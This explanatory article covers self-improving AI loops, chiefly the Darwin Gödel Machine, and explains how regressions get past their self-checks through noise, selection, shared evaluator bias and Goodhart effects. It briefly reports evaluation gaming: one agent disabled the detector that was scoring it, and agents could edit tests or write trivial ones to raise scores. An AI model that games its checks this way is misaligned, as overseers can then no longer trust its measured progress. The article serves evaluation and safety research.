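# Self-checking loops in self-improving AI: why a system that tests its own changes can miss regressions

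## How a self-checking improvement loop works and how a regression gets through

A self-improving AI system changes part of itself, such as its code, written instructions or neural network weights, and keeps the changes that appear to help. Most of these systems check each new version before it takes over by scoring it on a set of tasks. The system then repeats the cycle from whatever it kept, often many times and without a person reading each change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts the field by what the system improves: its behaviour in use, the policy it learns in training, its own evaluator, or the research process that produces AI systems.

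The check is meant to keep out harmful changes, but a new version may pass it after losing some of the old one's ability, either overall or on particular tasks while the total score rises. Software engineers call such a loss a *regression*.

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used test results instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A valid proof would rule out regressions, but tests can miss them because they cover only a sample of tasks.

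### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for working on software. The starting version has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The language model stays fixed, and only the Python code around it changes. The agents' scores come from two public benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with automatic scoring. SWE-bench Verified uses real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot uses programming tasks in several languages. A run on either benchmark produces 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel.

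A round begins with the choice of a parent. The program keeps its working versions in an archive and draws one at random, with the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and $n$ the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solved a fifth gets about 0.05, so the loop is roughly ten times as likely to build on the better one.

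Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch it attempted and the benchmark's tests for that task. o1 then writes one suggestion as a feature request. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent. This agent is a *candidate*, a proposed version that the loop has not yet accepted. The loop compares a candidate with the *incumbent*, the version currently in use. The closest equivalent in this system is the parent. The *generator* is the part of a loop that proposes candidates, and it is usually a language model. In this system, o1 and the parent together form the generator.

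The *evaluator* is whatever scores a candidate inside the loop. It can be a benchmark, a test suite or a model acting as judge, and here it is the benchmark with its tests. On SWE-bench, every candidate first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can still edit code. Candidates that can still edit code then attempt another 50. The loop bases its choices on the resulting score, called the *development score*.

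An agent that solves more than 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive moves on to a validation stage, where it attempts those 60 tasks plus 140 more. The testing is staged to limit cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350 and a whole run costs about $22,000.

An *acceptance rule* then uses the scores to decide whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The Darwin Gödel Machine has an unusually lenient rule. A candidate enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of candidates met this condition. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive but are less likely to be chosen as parents. This leniency can help, since the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent includes two dips in score, but that benefit depends on the archive. In a comparison run without an archive, each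 working version replaced the last, and Zhang and colleagues report that a poor edit then made later improvements harder. That run improved from 20.0% to 23.0% on SWE-bench, while the full system reached 50.0%.

Other loops rely more on comparing each new version with the one it came from. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) describes the general pattern for systems that rewrite a prompt or a piece of code. A gate compares the original (the parent) and the rewrite (the child) on a task reward, then keeps or drops the child accordingly. The paper's experiments use validation pools of only 12 to 30 examples because labelling more is expensive, so a single example moves the score by three to eight points.

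Loops that change prompts or skills (stored procedures that an agent retrieves when a task needs them) follow the same steps, but the candidate is text that a person can read and revert. Loops that change weights turn scored attempts into training data. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that the resulting update can affect many more decisions and is harder to trace or reverse.

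None of the scores so far is a safe estimate of how good the final agent is, because the loop used them to choose it. A safe estimate requires a *protected test*, whose tasks and results play no part in the loop's choices. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this an audit in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) likewise requires that improvements its loop selects on some tasks remain useful on tasks that had no part in the selection.

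The Polyglot run shows why. The score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks that the loop used, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, even though the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks. Some of the difference may be luck, since the loop selected its highest-scoring agent. Some may be *benchmark overfitting*, where gains on the tasks used for selection do not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. These figures are not enough to separate the two. Most of the gain looks real, though, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which was developed without any Polyglot tasks, scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

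### Losses inside a rising total

Suppose the incumbent passes 70 of 100 tasks and the candidate passes 74. The totals suggest a modest improvement. Task by task, the same result could look like this:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 64 | 6 |
| Incumbent fails | 10 | 20 |

The candidate passes ten tasks that the previous version failed and fails six that the previous version passed. Those six are local regressions, and a rule that uses only totals accepts them along with the ten gains. An overall regression would be a fall in the total, say from 70 to 66, and almost any acceptance rule would catch it if the scores were accurate.

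Zhou and colleagues separate gains from losses, which would expose such regressions. Let $F^+$ be the fraction of tasks that the candidate newly solves and $F^-$ the fraction that it newly fails. The change in the total is $F^+ - F^-$, here $0.10 - 0.06 = 0.04$. The change would also be 0.04 for a candidate that newly solved 4% of tasks and newly failed none, or for one that newly solved 30% and newly failed 26%, so both terms are needed to tell these cases apart.

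How much the six losses matter depends on which tasks they are. Losing six scattered puzzles may be acceptable if the agent gains ten others, but the trade is a bad one if all six tested whether the agent leaves a user's files alone. The total is the same in both cases. The losses also need confirming, because language models give different answers on different runs. A task that the incumbent passed once and the candidate failed once may not be a real loss.

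An average score can also fall when more tasks improve than get worse. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared AI research agents with and without access to earlier experience. For one model, Kimi, experience raised the score on 17 of 32 tasks and lowered it on 10, yet the mean change was slightly below zero.

A *false acceptance* (some papers say "false promotion") occurs when the loop accepts a candidate that is actually no better than the incumbent, or worse. The term applies to the candidate as a whole, so if the rise from 70 to 74 reflects a real improvement, accepting the candidate is not a false acceptance, even though the candidate lost six abilities. It would be a false acceptance if the four extra points were due to luck.

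### Four ways through the check

In the example, the losses are on record, so a stricter rule could act on them. In other cases, losses often go unrecorded. There are four ways a loss can go unrecorded or be recorded as something else.

The simplest way a regression gets through is that no test covers the lost ability. A benchmark samples a few abilities, and an edit can damage any of the others without lowering the score. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine all come from two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, so an edit that hurt the agent only on numerical software would pass both opening stages unnoticed. Chen and colleagues cite an observed case in ECG-RSI, a loop for models that read electrocardiograms. The error rate on the feedback set fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds, while three of seven external benchmarks got worse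 in the last round.

A test can also cover the ability but return the wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues report that RSIAgent's internal verifier passed work that failed the official rubric. A *blind spot* is a whole class of faults that an evaluator systematically fails to detect. Blind spots are more dangerous when the generator tends to commit those same faults. A *shared error* is a mistake that the generator makes and the evaluator also misses, more often than chance would predict. If an evaluator misses one fault in ten on average, but half of the faults typical of its generator, those typical faults get through at five times the average rate. An evaluator that performs well on average can therefore be a poor check on the generator it is paired with.

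Even an unbiased evaluator can miss a regression because of noise and selection. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus some error, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose error was in its favour. In the earlier example, if each of the sixteen changed tasks had been equally likely to go either way, the candidate would still have come out ahead by 10 to 6 or better about 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that in a system called Athanor, a winning candidate's first evaluation exceeded the mean of later repeats in 19 of 23 cases.

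Finally, the evaluator may have changed between the two scores. A rise from 70 to 74 means little if the second test was easier. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a loop that develops agents to write computer-checkable mathematical proofs. The loop changes its own benchmark as it runs, so a higher score in a later generation need not mean a better agent. The paper compares generations on a fixed set of 244 other problems, which is a protected test in the strict sense.

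*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) protects the evaluator instead. Its learned evaluators stay fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the loop tests challengers against the current evaluator on a fixed set of objective or human labels before replacing it. This keeps successive evaluators comparable, but a new evaluator can still score an old output differently, so the system has to re-score earlier agents when it needs them. Evaluators can also change in ways their designers didn't intend. In a side experiment, one Darwin Gödel Machine agent disabled the detector that was scoring it.

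Repetition makes all of this worse, because the loop builds the next candidate on top of a misjudged one and selects on the same measure again. *Goodhart drift* is the growing gap between a measure and what it stands for as a system is selected on that measure. Unlike benchmark overfitting, it may not show up on fresh tasks. If no test measured maintainability, for example, an agent could pass new tests as readily as old ones while its code became harder to maintain.

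Zhang and colleagues openly make an assumption of this sort in the Darwin Gödel Machine, that a system with a higher score on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is guided by a different measure, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as productivity across a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants.

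### Why "validation" can add so little

A second round of testing closes these gaps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. In many loops, the two rounds share the same tasks, judge or author.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests an agent on 200 tasks only if it first does well on 60 of them. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40%, but it gets lucky and solves 30 of the 60. It should solve about 56 of the 140 new tasks. If the first 60 results are counted again, its total is 86 of 200, or 43%. The larger test shrinks the overestimate from 10 percentage points to 3, but those 3 points now appear to be the result of a 200-task evaluation. Scoring the 140 new tasks separately would avoid this without running any more tasks.

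The generator can also have access to the tests. The benchmark's tests are hidden from a Darwin Gödel Machine agent while it works on a task, but o1 has access to them when it suggests the next change, so it could suggest a change that fits the tests without solving the underlying problem. The setup did not prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of it when they inspected the logs and modifications by hand, and the transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot supports their finding.

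Tasks labeled "held out" can still influence which changes a loop keeps. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence* (2026; not the survey by Zhou and colleagues with the same main title) includes held-out evaluation among the checks a change must pass, and its formula for the loop makes the held-out tasks an input to the selection step. This check is sensible, but after several rounds the held-out score is in effect a development score, and measuring the final system requires another set of tasks. Chen and colleagues found that 14 of 90 studies of recursive self-improvement used their evaluation tasks for selection as well, for example to decide which version to report.

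Validating a change on fresh tasks does not change the judge. If the same model grades both the first attempt and the validation run, it will make the same kinds of mistakes in both, and a candidate that won by exploiting those mistakes will win again. Using a different model for validation helps only if the two models do not misjudge the same outputs, and knowing that they have different names is not enough to tell.

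A *self-written test* is a test or runtime check produced by the same system whose work it judges, and it tends to cover what that system was already thinking about. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine contains an example. One agent, from which many later ones descend, gave itself a command that replaces an exact string in a file and wrote five tests for it: a normal replacement, a missing string, a repeated string, missing parameters and a file that does not exist. The same edit deleted the older command for overwriting a whole existing file, and none of the five tests checks for that. The loss did little harm because the agent could still overwrite files through the shell, and its score came from the benchmark rather than from these tests. A loop that used only those five tests to validate the change would have accepted the deletion.

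## What the mathematics says about noise, selection and shared bias

Running those five tests a second time would not have exposed the deletion, because they would have passed again. A lucky score is different, since a repeat will usually bring it down. Chen and colleagues write both kinds of error into one equation. For a candidate $c$,

$$r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + \varepsilon(c)$$

Here $r$ is the development score and $u$ is true performance, the average score the candidate would get over all tasks of the relevant kind. The bias $b$ is an error that repeats every time the evaluator scores the same candidate, such as extra credit for long answers. The noise $\varepsilon$ varies by chance and averages zero.

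Part of the noise is variation between runs, which repeating the same tasks averages out. The rest comes from the choice of tasks. An agent that happens to suit the 100 tasks in a benchmark will keep scoring well each time they are repeated, so detecting this kind of noise requires new tasks.

Chen and colleagues also assume that scores and true performance share a scale. A judge's ratings from 1 to 10 might rank candidates in the same order as their true pass rates, but a gain in ratings would still not show how much the pass rate had risen.

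### Apparent progress from useless proposals

Suppose a loop's proposals are all exactly as good as the system it started with. The loop scores each proposal once and accepts it if the score beats the current system's recorded score. Assume for now that every score has an independent error drawn from the same continuous distribution, so ties never happen.

The $i$-th proposal then gets in only if it has the highest score among the $i+1$ systems tested so far, counting the starting system. All of them are equally good, so each is equally likely to be on top, and the chance is $1/(i+1)$. Over $N$ proposals, the average number of acceptances is

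$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. Chen and colleagues call this the null-loop benchmark.

The recorded score rises along with the count. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the final recorded score exceeds the first by $\sigma\, m_{N+1}$ on average, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 70%, one score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} = 0.046$, or 4.6 points. The starting system and 99 proposals make 100 draws, and $m_{100}$ is 2.51, so the recorded score rises by about 11.5 points on average even though the true pass rate stays at 70%.

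Most of this false gain comes early. The first 25 proposals produce about 9 points, and continuing to 1,000 would bring the total to only about 15. A chart of the run would look much like one of real learning, with fast progress at first and then a plateau.

A protected test would show an average gain of zero, provided that its errors average zero for whichever system the loop picks. Chen and colleagues stress that this condition can fail even when the tasks are new, for instance if the protected test's grader is biased toward the same kind of output as the loop's evaluator.

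The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% as it created 80 new agents. If all 80 had been only as good as the starting agent, and each had been scored on 60 tasks with independent errors, the best score would still have shown a gain of about 12.5 points. Chance could therefore explain part of the 30-point rise, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

In real loops, though, the candidates are not independent. They all attempt the same tasks, and many are small edits of one another, so they tend to pass and fail together. When the loop compares two candidates, any error they share cancels out. Two unrelated systems with 70% pass rates would have different outcomes on 42% of tasks. If any two candidates differ on only 10%, the apparent gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.10/0.42}$, which reduces it to about 5.6 points.

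The table shows how much the answer depends on such details. Every row assumes 100 tasks, a 70% pass rate and 99 useless proposals. The counts would be somewhat lower if they accounted for ties.

| Errors and procedure | Accepted | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, incumbent's score kept | 4.2 | 11.5 points |
| Any two candidates differ on 10% of outcomes, incumbent's score kept | 4.2 | 5.6 points |
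| Identical errors | 0 | 0 points |
| Independent errors, incumbent tested again for each comparison | about 50 | 2.6 points |

Correlation reduces the gain but does not change the number of acceptances, because each proposal still has the same chance of being the best so far. Retesting the incumbent increases acceptances, because the incumbent no longer keeps its lucky score and every useless proposal has an even chance of replacing it. Retesting also makes the winner's score less inflated.

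The false gain can also be larger because real proposals are often edits of the incumbent, not the fresh draws the calculation assumes. An edit that changes little behaviour keeps most of the incumbent's luck on those particular tasks, so it needs only a little more luck to win. Over many rounds, these small gains can add up to more than the table shows. The generator may also use earlier results to target the tasks that failed. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, treat this dependence on earlier results as a separate source of false acceptances, which the usual corrections for repeated testing do not cover.

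Chen and colleagues offer the null loop as a reference point and do not claim that it bounds the error in real systems. They suggest measuring the effect directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Without such a control, researchers cannot tell from the mathematics how much of a particular gain was luck.

### How small a loss a test suite can detect

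Nothing gets worse in the null loop, because all its candidates are equally good. A regression requires a harmful proposal, which passes the system's test if the harm is small compared with the noise.

Take a suite of 500 tasks and a candidate whose true pass rate is 2 points below the incumbent's. Suppose the two have different outcomes on 10% of tasks, with the candidate newly solving 4% and newly failing 6%. On average it finishes 10 tasks behind. Let $d$ be the share of outcomes that differ, $\Delta$ the true change and $n$ the number of tasks. The measured change has a standard deviation of

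$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.02^2}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. A true loss of 2 points is therefore only 1.4 standard deviations below zero, and the normal approximation gives the candidate about an 8% chance of looking no worse than the incumbent. (Counting in whole tasks gives 9% if a tie counts as no worse and 7% if it does not.)

If the loop tests eight such candidates and their errors are independent, at least one looks no worse about half the time. This would happen less often if the candidates were similar and tested on the same tasks, because their errors would tend to go in the same direction.

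Smaller suites do much worse. On 60 tasks, the same candidate would tie or beat the incumbent about 39% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 1,350 tasks, or about 5,400 for a 1-point loss, because halving the loss quadruples the number of tasks needed. The chance also rises with the share of outcomes that differ. With 500 tasks and 20% of outcomes differing, a 2-point loss would look harmless about 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues find the same pattern for improvements, where the smallest gain their method can reliably detect grows with $\sqrt{d}$ and shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$.

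These chances add up over a run. Suppose a loop compares 100 such candidates with the incumbent, testing both on new tasks each time, and each candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent. The loop accepts about eight of them. If their losses add up, the system ends about 16 points below where it started, although no accepted candidate scored worse in its test than the version it replaced. Real loops also find improvements, which would offset some of this loss.

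A stricter rule can prevent most of the damage. Sun and colleagues use a paired sign test, which ignores the tasks on which both versions have the same outcome. A candidate that is no better wins at most half of the remaining tasks on average, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well as the candidate did. With 50 remaining tasks and a 5% threshold, the candidate has to win at least 32. One that is truly 2 points worse would pass about once in 2,000 tries, but the rule would also reject about two thirds of candidates that are truly 2 points better. Using more tasks would reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold would reduce one and increase the other.

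Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, sets out what it takes to control the risk over a whole run. Give each decision a limit $\delta_i$ on the chance of accepting a bad candidate. The chance of any false acceptance in $M$ decisions is then at most

$$\delta_1+\delta_2+\cdots+\delta_M$$

The decisions need not be independent, but the limit on each decision's risk must hold whatever happened earlier in the run. For a total risk of 5% over 100 decisions, an equal split allows each a 0.05% risk. In the example, keeping the chance that a 2-point loss looks harmless to 0.05% would take about 2,700 tasks per decision. Reusing the same tasks each time would not automatically satisfy Lu's condition, because the candidates would depend on earlier results from those tasks.

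Retries also use up this budget. Lu gives the example of a checker that wrongly passes a faulty candidate one time in four. If the loop accepts the candidate when any of three checks passes, the chance of a false acceptance rises to 37/64, or 58%. Requiring a majority of the three lowers it to 5/32, or 16%.

The benefit of a majority vote depends on the checks erring independently and the checker being right more often than not. Neither assumption is safe when the checker is a language model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that eight answers to the same question carried about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Repeating a check averages out noise but does not correct bias. If a judge passes a certain fault 90% of the time, the majority of three votes passes it 97% of the time, even if the votes are independent.

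### When the audit grader shares the bias

Loops tend to select for bias even when the generator doesn't target it. The acceptance rule uses only the sum $u+b+\varepsilon$ of true performance, bias and noise, so a high score is evidence that each part is somewhat above average. Suppose the three parts vary independently and normally among candidates, with standard deviations of 2 points for true performance, 2 for bias and 4 for noise. The variances are 4, 4 and 16, so if a candidate scores 12 points above average, on average 2 of those points come from true performance, 2 from bias and 8 from noise. Retesting it on new tasks with the same judge would, on average, remove the 8 points of noise and leave a measured gain of 4 points, which is still twice the true gain.

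A different grader may do better, depending on how much of the bias it shares. Chen and colleagues write the audit score as

$$\hat a(c) = u(c) + \lambda\, b(c) + \xi(c)$$

where $\xi$ is the audit's own error and $\lambda$ is the share of the evaluator's bias that carries over. A grader with unrelated errors has $\lambda = 0$, and the original judge used in the same way has $\lambda = 1$. Now subtract the starting system's audit score from the final system's. If $\xi$ averages zero for every system the loop could select, it drops out, which leaves

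$$\text{audited gain} = \text{true gain} + \lambda \times \text{rise in bias}$$

on average. An audit can therefore confirm a regression as an improvement. Say the system truly loses 2 points while its bias rises by 8. Leaving noise aside, the development score goes up by 6. An audit grader with $\lambda = 0.5$ reports a gain of 2 points. It would have to share less than a quarter of the bias to report a loss.

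Chen and colleagues add a stronger result for the case where every accepted change raises the bias by at least $\delta$. The audit then overstates the gain by at least $\lambda\delta$ times the expected number of accepted changes, so ten changes with $\delta = 1$ point and $\lambda = 0.5$ would add at least 5 false points. This condition is hard to meet because selection raises bias only on average, and a particular change may well lower it.

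The two graders' scores are not enough to determine $\lambda$, however many tasks they grade. Suppose the development score rises by 10 points and the audit score by 7, with no noise in either. This gives two measurements for three unknowns: the true gain, the rise in bias and $\lambda$. Each row below fits the measurements exactly.

| $\lambda$ | Rise in bias | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 |
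| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30 | −20 |

Perfect agreement between the graders would not show whether there is new bias. If both report a gain of 10, there may be none, or both may have exactly the same bias.

An independent reference can separate the true gain from the rise in bias. If a grader whose errors are unrelated to $b$ finds a true gain of 4 points, the rise in bias must be 6 and $\lambda$ must be 0.5. As possible references, Chen and colleagues mention an executable check of the claimed property, a panel of experts with measured agreement, and a fixed set of labelled examples. Each is a reference only for the property it covers, so a test suite that checks whether code runs correctly can't be used to estimate bias in judging whether the code is maintainable.

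Using a model from another company does not remove the need for this measurement. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a judge came to accept false answers that judges from other model families also accepted. Shared bias is probably worst when a model grades its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models judging answers to medical image questions accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. But Chen and colleagues point out that even the same model may share less of its own bias when given a different prompt or task.

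*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contains a related proof about a single evaluator. If two inputs produce the same percept in an agent, its reports about them must match when each is shown alone. If a sound patch and a faulty patch look identical to a judge, it therefore cannot discover the difference by examining them one at a time, and asking it to reflect on its weaknesses will not help. Showing both patches together creates a new input to which the result does not apply, so a direct comparison may expose a fault that separate grading misses.

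The coupled-audit model's weak point is that it uses a single number for $\lambda$. Two judges may fully share a bias toward long answers but not a tendency to accept missing error handling, and how much they share each bias can change as the loop runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers in reinforcement learning, finds that learned verifiers lose accuracy as the system they score changes. A value of $\lambda$ measured on early candidates may therefore be wrong for later ones.

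Lu subtracts an allowance from the measured gain to account for the gap between evaluation and real use. If the evaluation could overstate the real gain by up to 3 points, a measured gain of 4 points supports a claim of 1 point, before any correction for noise. Adding tasks reduces the noise correction but not the allowance, and evidence from outside the evaluation must justify the allowance's size.

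### How hidden faults collect among accepted changes

Treating bias as an average adjustment to the score hides the effect of a blind spot. Suppose that of a generator's 1,000 proposals, 100 are better than the incumbent, 100 have a fault in the evaluator's blind spot, and 800 have faults the evaluator can detect.

| Proposal | Number | Pass rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 90% | 90 |
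| Hidden fault | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Visible fault | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 188 |

The evaluator rejects 802 of the 900 bad proposals (89%), but 98 of the 188 proposals it accepts are still bad (52%). Hidden faults make up only 11% of all bad proposals but 92% of the bad proposals accepted, because the evaluator rejects nearly all the others.

The check is still useful, because without it 90% of accepted proposals would be bad. Catching more of the visible faults would help little, since 50% of accepted proposals would still be bad even if the evaluator caught them all. Running the same evaluator a second time, with independent noise, also leaves the share at about 50%, because it passes better proposals and hidden faults at the same rate. Adding a different evaluator that caught half of the hidden faults and passed everything else would reduce the share to 37%.

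Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive a general formula for loops that generate items, check them and learn from those that pass. Let $M$ be the share of proposals that are new and valid, $U$ the share that are invalid, $r$ the pass rate for new valid ones and $q$ the pass rate for invalid ones. When repeats within a batch are rare, the invalid share of newly accepted items is approximately

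$$\frac{qU}{rM+qU}$$

In the example, $M = 0.1$, $U = 0.9$, $r = 0.9$ and $q = 98/900$, which gives the same 52%.

The formula also shows why an evaluator that was good enough early in a run may fail later. Easy improvements run out, so $M$ falls. If 20 of the proposals in the example were better instead of 100, and the numbers of faulty ones stayed the same, 84% of the accepted proposals would be bad even though the evaluator had not changed. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. To keep bad proposals to 10% of those accepted, the evaluator could pass only about 1.1% of bad ones when one proposal in ten is better, and about 0.2% when one in fifty is.

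Both calculations assume a fixed mix of proposals, but a loop that learns from what it accepts changes the mix. If another 100 proposals had hidden faults instead of visible ones, 68% of the accepted proposals would be bad. Avestimehr and colleagues show how such a shift could build up in a simple retraining model. When one accepted item keeps receiving a higher training score than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a constant factor each round. If the ratio grew by 10% a round, it would reach about 17 times its starting value after 30 rounds. Tying each update to a fixed original distribution caps this growth, though the faulty items stay in the accepted set.

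Whether the generator can find and repeatedly exploit the evaluator's errors may matter more than how often the evaluator errs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that false passes the trained system could exploit led to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slowed learning. When the system could not trigger a systematic error, the damage was gradual or limited. The review describes this evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere. It also found that a small amount of external checking recovered most of what systems lost by generating their own rewards, which is encouraging where checking every decision against an independent reference is impractical.

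The 52% counts changes but does not measure the size of their effects. If the effects add, and each better proposal gains 2 points while each faulty one loses 1, the accepted set is still a large net improvement, but it becomes a large net loss if each faulty one loses 3. The example also treats "better" and "faulty" as fixed labels, whereas in a real system a later edit may repair a fault or make it worse.

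### Which kinds of Goodhart's law apply

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four variants. The calculations above fall mostly under the *regressional* variant, in which the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The null loop is the extreme case, in which true performance does not vary and noise alone determines what is selected.

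*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this variant to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives a correction. These views are compatible. With the variances used earlier, true performance accounts for 4 of the 24 units of variance in the scores, so the correction would credit a candidate with only a sixth of its lead over the average. This removes the overestimate of the gain if the variances are right, but the same candidate still wins if all the scores are equally noisy.

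*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, questions whether this belongs under Goodhart's law. It argues that the original law does not seem to be about regressional effects and that any definition broad enough to include them covers a great deal. The null loop supports the objection to some extent, because its scores mislead even though no one is aiming at the measure, and testing on new tasks is enough to correct them.

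*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the measure and the goal no longer correlate. A loop might raise its pass rate through better engineering until only special-case code can pass the remaining tests. This change would be hard to predict from data on ordinary candidates. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that maximizes test coverage by writing trivial tests, which run every line of code without checking what the code does.

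In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Passing tests usually indicate correct code because a programmer worked on the code until it passed. An agent that edits the tests can make them pass without correcting the code. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled its detector is an especially direct example, since it changed the measurement but not the underlying behaviour.

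In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The hidden-fault example needs no such agent, because selection fills the accepted set with hidden faults even if the generator produces them by accident. A generator that deliberately aimed at the blind spot would produce a similar list of accepted faults, so the list is poor evidence of intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) avoids the question of intent by treating the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator.

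Assuming that errors are normally distributed may make these problems look milder than they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimization depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization does not advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Long-tailed errors make harm more likely.

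Test scores are bounded, so their errors can't be infinite, but rare and very large errors are still possible. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 scores 100% without solving anything. The chance of getting at least one such proposal is 2% among 20 proposals and 63% among 1,000. A loop that replaces its current version only when a new one scores higher would then keep that proposal permanently, because no later score could exceed 100%.

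## Experiments on whether models make and miss the same mistakes

Only experiments can show how often two systems make the same mistakes and give a value for $\lambda$, the share of an evaluator's bias that carries over to a second grader. Software engineers ran the best-known experiment of this kind in the 1980s to find out whether separately written programs could check one another.

### Programs written separately that fail together

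The idea being tested was N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program without contact, all the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 will fail together on only one in a million. Some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software without knowing the correct outputs, by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed.

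For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. Each program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

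Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs too. If their failures were independent, those two programs would be expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment.

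Knight and Leveson trace the common faults they describe to gaps in understanding, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. Others tested whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do.

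The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the technique, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the acceptance tests too few and the development process too casual. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than any for which the critics had published a rate, and that none of the critics' own studies had tested independence statistically. Counting identical faults was no substitute for such a test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

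That is one side's account, but it cites a joint study, led by NASA, of 20 programs from four universities, whose results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the study as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors.

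Voting still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a single program failed about 700 times per million inputs, and a group of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once per million.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The faults recurred across tools and programming languages, and many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

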